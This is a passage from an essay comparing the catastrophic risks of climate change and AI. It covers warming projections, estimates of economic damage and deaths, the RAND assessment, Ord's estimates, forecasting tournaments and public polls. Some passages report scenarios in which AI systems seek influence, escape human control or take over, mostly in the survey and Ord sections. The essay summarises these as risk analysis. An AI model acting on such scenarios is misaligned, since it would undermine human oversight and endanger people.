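| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The second row comes from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a research group that assesses governments' climate policies. If governments also met every target they have only announced, the group's figure would fall to 1.9°C. The two rows are less alike than they look because their figures carry different probabilities. The Tracker's figures are medians, so warming is as likely to be above them as below. UNEP's 2.6°C carries a 66% probability, as OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026) notes, and by UNEP's usual convention this is the chance of staying at or below that level.

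### The chance of much higher warming

Warming could be much higher than the median of 2.7°C. Common Dreams reported in 2024 that the Tracker, which had the same median then, estimated a 33% chance of more than 3°C by 2100 and a 10% chance of more than 3.6°C. For unchanged policies, Hausfather gives a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C, with a 5% chance of less warming and a 5% chance of more. Warming would also continue after 2100, with a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. E&E News' *95% chance global temperatures surpass 2 degrees* (2025) cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that on current trends the world has less than a 5% chance of staying below 2°C.

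Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide and how much extra carbon warmer soils and forests will release. Hausfather concludes in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* that these uncertainties make it hard to rule out 4°C even if emissions follow current policies. He also cites a survey in which 58% of UN climate assessment authors saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100.

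The worst emissions paths have nevertheless become less plausible. In the highest scenario from each of the three previous rounds of UN assessments, warming reached 4.6 to 4.9°C by 2100. In the highest new scenario, governments repeal existing climate policies and warming reaches 3.3°C, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. Cheap solar power, wind power and batteries have made a century of growing coal use hard to imagine. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the previous highest scenario and current policies to real progress, because that scenario was never likely.

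### From temperature to lost output

A global average temperature is a poor guide to what people will experience, because land warms more than the oceans, and warming also brings hotter heatwaves, heavier rain from storms and higher seas. The harm depends on these hazards, who lives in the affected places and how well they can cope, which correspond to hazard, exposure and vulnerability in Liu and colleagues' equation. Economists have tried three main ways of estimating the resulting loss of output.

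The oldest is the damage function, a formula that converts a temperature into a percentage of output. In the 2023 version of DICE, a model that the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus developed, the formula is roughly:

*Loss (% of output) = 0.35 × (warming in °C)²*

One formula for climate damage puts the loss of global economic output at 3.1% for 3°C of warming and only about 12.5% for 6°C. Researchers build such formulas by adding up estimates for farming, coasts, health and other sectors, without observations of a world at either temperature. In 2017, Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner pooled earlier estimates, corrected for studies that reused one another's data, and put the loss at 3°C at roughly 7 to 10%.

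A second method uses past weather. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared each country's growth in its hotter and cooler years and found in 2015 that output grows fastest at an average temperature of about 13°C. Burke and other co-authors later estimated that 2.5 to 3°C of global warming would leave output per person 15 to 25% lower in 2100 than it would be without further warming.

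These larger figures depend on whether heat lowers the level of output or its rate of growth. Suppose the world warms steadily by another 1.5°C by 2100. If each degree lowers the level of output by 1%, output in 2100 is 1.5% lower than it would have been without that warming. If each degree instead takes one percentage point off annual growth, the average loss of 0.75 points a year compounds over 74 years to about 43%. Data on past weather cannot show which is right. In 2021, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 versions of the equations used to relate temperature to output. Versions with a level effect predicted losses of 1 to 3% by 2100, while versions with a growth effect allowed anything from an 84% loss to a 359% gain.

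Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used a third method in a 2024 working paper, examining years in which the whole planet was unusually warm. They found that 1°C of extra global temperature lowers world output by about 12% after six years, and they expect output to be more than 50% lower by 2100 if warming reaches about 3°C. They say the estimate is so high because global temperature, unlike the temperature of one country, is closely related to storms, droughts and other extremes. But each year has only one global temperature, so they had about 60 observations from 1960 to 2019, and the natural swings among them were a few tenths of a degree. Projecting the damage from 3°C means multiplying the effect of those swings by ten or more, which is a large extrapolation.

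### A retracted estimate

One of the best-known high estimates of economic damage is no longer valid. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz reported in *Nature* in April 2024 that world income would be 19% lower by about 2050 than without climate change, whatever countries did about emissions from then on. They compared weather and economic output in more than 1,600 regions and allowed for the effects of one bad year lasting up to ten years.

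Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang then found that anomalous figures for Uzbekistan accounted for much of the result. When they left the country out, the predicted loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz separately pointed out that the estimate looked more precise than it was because it treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence, when they tend to share the same weather and economic shocks.

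After Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and the method, their estimate of the loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They judged the changes too substantial for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025. The retraction is not evidence that the low estimates are right, since Burke, Hsiang and Miguel had found a loss of about 23% under high emissions using different data.

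### Poorer than expected but richer than today

All these losses are relative to a future with no further warming, or with no warming at all, and that future is usually much richer than the present. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it reaches 4.3 times today's level by 2100. A 20% loss would reduce this to about 3.5 times. Income would still grow, but by 1.7% a year instead of 2%.

| Estimate at about 3°C | Loss | Income in 2100 (today = 1), at 2% growth | At 1% growth |
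|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2023 version | 3% | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Howard and Sterner | 7–10% | 3.9–4.0 | 1.9 |
| Burke and co-authors | 15–25% | 3.2–3.7 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Bilal and Känzig | 50% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The comparison with a world depression can therefore mislead. A depression makes people poorer than they were before, whereas people in 2100 who lost the same 15% to climate change would usually still be better off than their grandparents.

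This reassurance depends on growth that may not happen. If incomes grew 1% a year and warming caused the loss Bilal and Känzig estimate, average income in 2100 would be about the same as today. In most cases, the new climate scenarios assume 10 to 25% less income per person in 2100 than the previous set, a reduction as large as several of the estimates of climate damage. The reduction comes mainly from revised population and growth forecasts.

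Averages also hide the harm to the people most at risk. Assuming very high emissions, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) projected that 5% of countries would be poorer in 2100 than today if the world economy grew fast, and 43% if it grew slowly. Most of these countries are hot and already poor. A weakness of these models, as of the economic models of AI, is that they allow for falling output but not for the collapse of governments.

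### How many people could die

Extreme cold and extreme heat both kill, so warming prevents some deaths while causing others. Tamma Carleton and co-authors studied death records from 40 countries and found that people in richer places, and in places used to heat, are much less likely to die on a hot day. Including the cost of adapting, they valued the extra risk of death under high emissions at about 3.2% of world output in 2100. They projected that cold countries would benefit and that hot, poor countries would lose heavily. Heat also kills people in rich countries. Climate Action Tracker puts the death toll from heat in Europe in the summer of 2026 at more than 50,000.

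The World Health Organization once projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, or five million over the two decades. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that warming of 4.1°C by 2100 would cause 83 million extra deaths over the century, while holding it to 2.4°C would cut the number to about nine million. His estimate includes only deaths from temperature, not those from floods, storms and war.

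Bressler's higher figure is more than eight times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković considered clearly catastrophic, but only about a tenth of the forecasters' threshold of 800 million deaths within five years.

### The argument over worst outcomes

Luke Kemp and co-authors argued in "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that researchers know too little about the worst outcomes of climate change. They proposed research on four questions: whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it could cause mass human deaths, how failures could spread through fragile societies, and how to assess these risks together with other global dangers. They treated warming of 3°C or more by 2100 as extreme, and defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

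They based their case on risk management rather than on a prediction of collapse. An unlikely outcome can still account for much of the expected harm if it is bad enough. They also warned that even if warming did not bring civilisation down, it could leave people less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo, writing in the same journal that year, complained that people often warn of civilisation's collapse without saying what they mean. They defined it as a society's loss of the ability to keep order and supply necessities such as food and water, and described three degrees of it:

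- In a *local collapse*, this happens in some vulnerable places while others carry on.
- In a *broken world*, local collapses are widespread, and the remaining governments and large cities struggle with shortages of food and water.
- In a *global collapse*, people abandon nearly all large cities, no state still functions and the world's population falls sharply.

Separating these degrees is useful because the evidence for them differs so much. Droughts have contributed to the fall of particular societies, and many states today are weak enough for a local collapse to be plausible, but nobody has observed either of the other two degrees.

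Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and co-authors that climate research has paid too much attention to extreme scenarios. For years, researchers used coal-dominated emissions paths and often presented them as business as usual. Burgess and his colleagues think overstating the danger also does harm, including by causing needless despair. Kemp and co-authors answered that catastrophic risks remain both neglected and plausible.

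Each side is right about a different body of research. Researchers have published thousands of papers calculating how crops or rivers would respond to very high emissions, but few examining how a government might fail afterwards. The new scenarios support Burgess and his colleagues on emissions. "Climate Endgame" includes a projection that about two billion people could live in areas with average annual temperatures above 29°C by 2070, but it is based on an emissions path that warms the world more by 2100 than any of the new scenarios. However, Kemp and co-authors call warming extreme from 3°C, which is close to the central estimate for current policies.

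John Halstead's 2022 report *Climate Change & Longtermism* is the most detailed argument that claims of existential risk from climate change go too far. After reviewing the evidence on heat, farming, sea level, economic damage and conflict, he put the indirect risk of existential catastrophe at around 1 in 100,000, and wrote that he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. Much of his confidence comes from economic growth, which makes people less vulnerable to bad weather, and from the fall in likely emissions. His report came out before Bilal and Känzig's estimate, which would weaken the argument from growth if it holds up. His final figure also depends on personal judgements about how likely warming is to lead to war and how bad that war would be, so it is no firmer than Ord's estimates of the same kind.

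### Food, migration and war between nuclear powers

Halstead and Ord agree that the main existential danger from climate change is indirect. In the usual account, harvests fail, people move, governments quarrel over land and water, and a war breaks out between states with nuclear weapons. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before it.

The effect on food is the best established. Andrew Hultgren and co-authors estimated in 2025 that, even after farmers adapt, each additional degree of warming lowers the world's food production by about 120 calories per person per day. Warming from 1.4°C to 2.9°C would therefore lower it by about 180 calories, or nearly 7% of what people eat. The world could absorb that loss, because farmers feed about a third of all crop calories to animals. But food prices would rise, and the poorest people would be the first unable to buy enough. Simultaneous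 droughts in several major farming regions would be more dangerous than the average decline, especially if governments banned exports to protect their own people.

The World Bank projected in 2021 that climate change could lead as many as 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050, and that early action could reduce the number to 44 million. Many would move from farms to cities. But the entire populations of some countries may have to leave. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* cites a UN warning that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

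Researchers disagree about how climate affects conflict. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel combined 60 studies in 2013 and found that large departures from normal temperature or rainfall raise the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14%. Halvard Buhaug and others disputed their choice of studies and found no consistent pattern. Katharine Mach and colleagues then questioned 11 leading experts from both camps. The experts judged that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of the risk of armed conflict over the past century, and that poverty, weak states and earlier violence mattered more. They estimated a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk, and a 26% chance at 4°C. Nearly all of this research concerns fighting within countries.

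There is no statistical evidence on nuclear war caused by climate change, because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and climate played no part in their use. Researchers worry most about India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons and share the Indus river system. Their 1960 water treaty survived three wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 after a militant attack in Kashmir, which also led to four days of fighting between the two countries in May. Drought was not the cause, but scarcer water could make the next such crisis harder to settle. Lili Xia and co-authors estimate that if India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could cut harvests enough to kill more than two billion people.

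Estimates of existential risk from warming depend heavily on how much warming raises the chance of war and how likely war is to end in an existential catastrophe. Using Ord's figure of 1.7 percentage points for great-power war, 3°C of warming would add 0.17 points of existential risk if it made such a war 10% more likely, the same as in the earlier example of a depression. Halstead's best guess is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 points, which is 170 times smaller. It would require warming to have much less effect on war, war to be much less likely to end in an existential catastrophe, or both. Data on crops or migration cannot resolve this disagreement.

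### Severe, catastrophic or unrecoverable

The tests that applied to AI's economic effects can be used for climate change too.

| Outcome | Place under the definitions |
|---|---|
| Warming of about 2°C, with most states coping | Severe harm; terminal on a local scale for some island nations |
| Warming of about 3°C, with output below trend but still growing | Severe harm; a global catastrophe on the 2008 figures if slow losses count |
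| Broken world | Global catastrophe |
| Global collapse | Global catastrophe; existential only if civilisation never rebuilds |
| Permanent, massive cut in the number of people Earth can support | Possibly existential, even without a collapse |

The second row has the same difficulty as a hard transition caused by AI. Slow climate change can do enough total harm to count as a global catastrophe even if no single event would. Losing 3% of today's output each year would add up to more than $10 trillion in less than three years, even if the economy never shrank. Bressler's estimates suggest that deaths would also pass 10 million over the century if warming went much above 2.4°C.

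Warming would have to be extreme to cause human extinction directly. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would make some regions too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors, and that 11 to 12°C would do the same to most places where people now live. Later experiments suggest that the human body fails at somewhat lower temperatures than they assumed, but even 7°C of warming is far above the top of Hausfather's range for 2100. A runaway greenhouse effect, which Bostrom lists as a possible cause of extinction, looks even less likely. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in 2012 that carbon dioxide emissions probably could not cause one even in principle, though they warned that scientists understand very hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

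Some effects of climate change are irreversible on any human timescale, but even permanent damage to the planet need not be existential. If the Greenland ice sheet passed the point where it could no longer sustain itself, it would keep melting for a thousand years or more and raise the sea by about seven metres. This would flood many of today's largest cities, but their inhabitants would have centuries to build elsewhere.

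A collapse followed by failed recovery is a more plausible route. Climate change would hinder recovery in a way that an economic slump would not, because some of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for many thousands of years. Survivors would have to rebuild in a climate unlike the one in which people developed farming. They might also face rapid warming if governments had been cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and a war stopped the flights. Most of the suppressed warming would then return within a decade or two, a scenario that Seth Baum and co-authors called a double catastrophe in 2013.

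A hotter Earth could probably still support enough people to rebuild. The world had only about a billion inhabitants in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising, and a planet that could feed just a fifth of today's population would support 1.6 billion. That would be an appalling loss, and if it were permanent, someone who values the future by the number of lives in it could call it existential at Greaves's 50% threshold. But no mainstream projection for 3 or 4°C of warming comes near a loss that large, and later generations could reverse some of the warming. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. It doubts that removal on that scale is achievable, but a civilisation that kept its industry would have thousands of years to try.

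## Estimates and surveys that compare AI with climate change

Anyone who compares the dangers of AI and climate change has to rely partly on people's judgement, because researchers cannot show from climate science how likely a hotter world is to go to war, or from economic models of AI whether governments would survive a collapse in wages. Researchers have collected such judgements from policy analysts, philosophers, forecasters and the public, but very few concern AI's effects on jobs, wages or ownership.

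### RAND's assessment for the US government

Federal officials asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, to help with the assessment that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes.

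The researchers reviewed published research and asked the same questions about each hazard, including how a disaster might unfold and whether the danger would grow over the next decade. They looked for four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, societal instability (disruption of economies and governments), and reduced human capability, such as loss of health or of control over one's surroundings. Lasting exclusion could rate as a serious loss of capability even if nobody died. They also counted slow harms as possible global catastrophes, although the law refers to "events or incidents".

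RAND says the report estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible". Willis and colleagues gave no probability for AI and declined to rank the six hazards by probability. Geologists have a record of past supervolcanoes, but AI is new, and a single scale would hide this difference in evidence. Willis and colleagues would also have had little confidence in experts' guesses about such a new risk.

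| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems, then slower economic growth | Worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; could destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure, and disempower people |
| Likelihood | 2°C of warming is likely, but catastrophic only locally or regionally; more than 4°C has a probability of 1% or less | Deeply uncertain |
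| Evidence | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Recovery | Governments could expand existing methods | Not assessed, because the routes to catastrophe are too poorly defined |

In their RAND report, Willis and colleagues found no published study suggesting that a single climate event could kill a quarter of humanity, the threshold that Kemp and co-authors use, and judged that even a century of climate deaths would not reach it. Their probability for 4°C of warming is lower than Hausfather's model implies, partly because their figures, which come from UNEP, assume that countries also keep their commitments under the Paris Agreement.

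On AI, they pointed out that software has no physical force of its own, unlike an asteroid or a bomb. They treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, which Ord would call a risk factor. They found too little evidence that AI would cause a global catastrophe in this way within the 30 years they considered, and no compelling evidence that a superhuman system could take over in that time. Their examples of language models include GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they did not consider more recent systems.

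The AI chapter covers economic disruption only briefly. The main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software. Willis and colleagues imagine a similar AI failure spreading through the stock market before anyone could stop it. Their other examples of social and economic disruption involve political manipulation and attacks on infrastructure, and none involves mass job loss, falling wages or concentrated ownership. Because they did not examine these possibilities, their doubts about an AI catastrophe provide little evidence about the risk of a wage collapse.

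They did describe in general terms how such disruption could become a catastrophe. In their judgement, the outcome would depend more on how weak and interconnected society's systems already were than on any revolutionary ability of AI. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about vulnerability.

Some RAND researchers have gone further in public. At a 2024 event, Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the assessment, said AI, like climate change, might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's control over their lives. RAND reported that another panellist, Jonathan Welburn, was concerned about inequality. These are personal views and include no estimate of how likely either outcome is.

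The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) narrowed 302 hazards to ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, using published research and an expert survey. It put climate change and AI in a separate group, as the most transformative processes, because either could create new hazards or make existing ones worse. The review supports calling both risk factors but does not show which is larger.

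### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that AI whose goals conflict with ours has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

He reached the two figures differently. For AI, he started from surveys of researchers, which suggested roughly an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. He put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at about one in five. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10.

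Toby Ord looked for a way that warming could directly cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. He considered a runaway greenhouse effect, unbearable heat and the failure of farming, and found none of them convincing at plausible levels of warming. His estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from climate change is mostly an allowance for what scientists may have missed.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, AI would be about 11 or 900 times as dangerous as climate change, instead of 100 times. AI would still rank as the greater danger, but only for readers who accept his reasoning about AI, and the one-in-five step in it is a personal judgement that no data can confirm.

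Neither figure includes the dangers most relevant here. If obedient AI systems let a few owners exclude everyone else, that would not count as a catastrophe from hostile AI and would belong, if anywhere, in Ord's category of other human-made risks, to which he gave 1 in 50. His climate figure covers only the direct effects of warming.

In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, largely because the worst emissions paths had become less likely. He thought the news about AI was mixed.

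### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's estimates may be eccentric, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get a large group to agree. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, which was to bring together superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and experts on particular dangers, and offer prizes for accuracy. If the two groups learned from each other, their estimates should move closer together.

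The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast in four stages, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute also rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute used the one-tenth threshold for a catastrophe, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

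| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes a catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Climate change causes either | Not asked | Not asked |

The organisers asked about climate matters such as future temperatures and the spread of clean energy, but not about the probability that climate change would cause a catastrophe or extinction. The tournament therefore provides no evidence on whether forecasters consider AI more or less dangerous than climate change.

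Readers also cannot work out a climate figure from the other answers. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, and the causes they considered separately account for about half of that. The rest would cover every other possible cause, not just climate change, and medians from different questions need not add up to the median for the total.

After months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was still about eight times that of the superforecasters. The institute examined this disagreement in a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

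That study's definition was strict enough to test the four cases. It counted extinction, and otherwise only outcomes in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A global collapse followed by rebuilding would not count, nor would lasting exclusion in a rich and populous world.

The institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in human well-being. On this question the gap nearly closed, with the sceptics at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. Many sceptics evidently had stronger doubts that AI would destroy humanity soon than that it could eventually do great harm. The wider question comes closer to covering lasting exclusion, although it does not separate economic causes from others.

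The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, especially the superforecasters, and were too optimistic about some climate technologies.

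Forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to distrust low estimates of risk that assumed progress would be slow. But the people who answered the near-term questions accurately did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so near-term accuracy cannot be used to judge whose long-term estimates are better. Predicting a test score three years ahead also requires different knowledge from predicting whether a society would recover from a crisis in 2090.

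### Why the AI figures cannot stand for economic disruption

Surveys of AI researchers have the same limitation. Willis and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was also 5% in an identical survey of 352 researchers in 2016, and 2% in a similar one of 296 researchers in 2019. People who build AI systems know a lot about what those systems can do, but they are not specialists in unemployment or the collapse of states.

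Some respondents to the 2022 survey also estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", wording that could cover economic disempowerment. Their median answer was again 5%. Other respondents estimated only the probability of such a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Subtracting the second estimate from the first should, in principle, leave the risk from all other causes, including economic ones.

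The second median was 10%, so subtracting it from the first gives minus 5%. This is impossible, because a narrower danger cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The two groups contained different people, and naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Nobody can work out the economic part of the risk from these answers.

Some surveys have asked about particular causes. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett received answers from 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause, supposing that AI had led to an existential catastrophe:

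- a single superintelligent system takes over;
- many AI systems seek influence and eventually escape human control;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose control of the future;
- AI contributes to a devastating war;
- people deliberately misuse AI.

Respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario dominated. The list did not include economic disruption, though the third scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, and an economic depression could contribute to the fourth.

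A larger survey by Katja Grace and co-authors did include economic harms. In 2023, they asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. Among respondents, 71% thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Another scenario was that near-complete automation would leave most people economically powerless, which is close to the economic half of lasting exclusion. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought at least substantial concern was warranted.

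These answers show that many AI researchers take economic harm seriously, but not how many consider it existential. Someone could be extremely concerned about inequality while expecting it to last only ten years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, also includes economic harms, but it covers only AI, so it can't be used to compare them with climate change.

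Whether economic disruption from AI ranks above climate change depends on which climate estimate one accepts and on the share of AI risk that comes from such disruption, which none of these surveys measures. If the researchers' 5% estimate of AI risk is right and 1% of that risk comes from economic disruption, the risk from disruption is 0.05%, or half of Ord's figure for climate change. If the share is 10%, the risk is 0.5%, or five times his figure. Halstead's climate estimate is a hundred times lower than Ord's, so even with the 1% share, the risk from disruption would be 50 times Halstead's figure.

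### How experts and the public rank the dangers

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and charities to score a long list of risks by severity. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

The top three risks on the ten-year list were environmental: extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, and critical change to the Earth's natural systems. Misinformation came fourth and inequality seventh. Respondents had already ranked AI sixth over ten years in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*.

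The Forum's ranking is compatible with Ord's because its respondents scored a different kind of harm. The Forum defines a global risk as one that would damage a significant proportion of the world's output, population or natural resources, and an outcome can meet that definition without being close to existential. The AI category also combines harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies, while unemployment is a separate item whatever its cause. A respondent worried about layoffs caused by AI could have scored either item highly.

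Other lists omit the economic danger from AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. A list of catastrophic risks can therefore include AI without including economic disruption from automation.

The public has generally been more worried about climate change than about AI. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reports a poll across 31 countries and territories in which 64% of people called climate change a very serious global challenge and 26% said the same of AI. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults about the most likely threats to human existence. Nuclear war was the most common choice, and few people chose AI.

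Both polls date from 2023, when most people had only just heard of chatbots, and neither asked people to rank job loss caused by AI. Two later polls show how much the results depend on the options offered. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 American adults which problems on a list were major threats to the country. The list included the condition of the world economy but not AI. Seven in ten said false information online was a major threat, and Democrats and younger people were more worried than others about climate change.

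In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The word "permanently" distinguishes lasting exclusion from a hard transition. But respondents were judging only whether the statement worried them. They did not estimate how likely it was or compare it with climate change.

People also rank dangers differently when asked about current problems in their own country. In its monthly survey *What Worries the World*, the polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries to choose the three issues that worry them most in their country. During 2025, more than a quarter typically chose unemployment and about one in six chose climate change. Probably few of those who chose unemployment were thinking mainly of AI, but the result suggests that public concern about AI would rise quickly if it caused large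 layoffs.

Even very large polls usually cover only one side of the comparison. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Hidden Consensus on Climate Change* (2026), for example, draws on more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories but focuses on climate change. A direct comparison would require asking the same people, in the same words, how likely AI job losses and warming each are to do permanent damage.

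### Whether existential warnings distract people

Some critics object to comparing dangers if one of them is speculative. They argue that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

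Researchers randomly assigned participants to read news headlines saying that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. All participants then rated their concern about various AI risks. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, as critics claim, the participants who read them should have become less concerned about those harms.

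Headlines about catastrophic AI risks raised concern about those risks without reducing concern about present harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whatever they had read. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

Job loss counts as an immediate risk in this division. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a summary in which Hoes lists it with bias and misinformation as a current threat that people put ahead of "sci-fi doom". The experiments therefore did not test messages that present job loss itself as a route to existential catastrophe. Such messages might make people take unemployment more seriously, or make a familiar worry sound far-fetched.

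Because participants were randomly assigned, the headlines probably caused the differences between groups, but the experiments measured only what people said soon after reading a few headlines. People can worry about two problems without worrying less about either, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. A year of news about extinction could crowd out other coverage even if every reader remained worried about bias and jobs.

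Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure concern about climate change. The nearest evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Matthew Sisco and co-authors tested whether people have a "finite pool of worry", in which worry about a new danger reduces worry about an old one. People paid less attention to climate change as the pandemic dominated the news, but they did not become less worried about it. If AI has the same effect, polls could still show strong concern about the climate while journalists and politicians spent less time on it.

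## The arguments over which risk should come first

A government or donor deciding where to spend the next million dollars needs to know more than which danger worries people most. A huge problem may already attract so much money that a little more makes no difference, or nobody may know how to solve it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, has a method of comparing problems that accounts for both possibilities. People who use it generally rank AI well above climate change, but the result is much less clear for AI-driven economic disruption.

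### How the method works

The method splits the value of an extra dollar into importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls the first two "scale" and "solvability", defines all three in a way that lets them be multiplied together:

- *Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved*
- *Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources*
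- *Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent*

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a problem kills a million people, the world spends $100 million on it, and doubling that spending would solve a tenth of the problem. The extra $100 million would save 100,000 lives at $1,000 each. If the world already spent $10 billion and doubling that still solved a tenth, each life saved would cost $100,000.

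Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. But neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons, and they may have ignored it because nobody can solve it.

The result also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of global health. Comparing one carefully chosen AI danger with all of climate change can favour AI for the same reason. Climate change also has neglected parts, such as cement production. According to 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, cars emit only about four times as much as cement production, but electric cars get far more than four times the attention.

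80,000 Hours scores each of the three factors, adding two points for every tenfold increase. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when one problem leads by four points, or a factor of 100. It treats a lead of three points (about a factor of 30) or less as a close call.

### Why 80,000 Hours puts AI first

80,000 Hours ranks problems by what one more person could achieve "on the margin", given what society already spends, as its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) explains. A low rank therefore does not mean the world should spend less on a problem.

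80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks three problems almost equally at the top: losing control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Climate change is in the next group, along with great-power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering and global health.

Neglectedness accounts for much of the gap. Governments and donors spend about $100 billion a year on climate change, and all climate finance, including private investment, comes to about $1.6 trillion. Research on keeping AI systems under control and aligned with people's intentions gets at most about $1 billion and employs about 1,000 people. Tractability favours climate change, because governments can measure emissions and already know of policies that reduce them, whereas AI researchers still disagree radically about what would make advanced AI safe.

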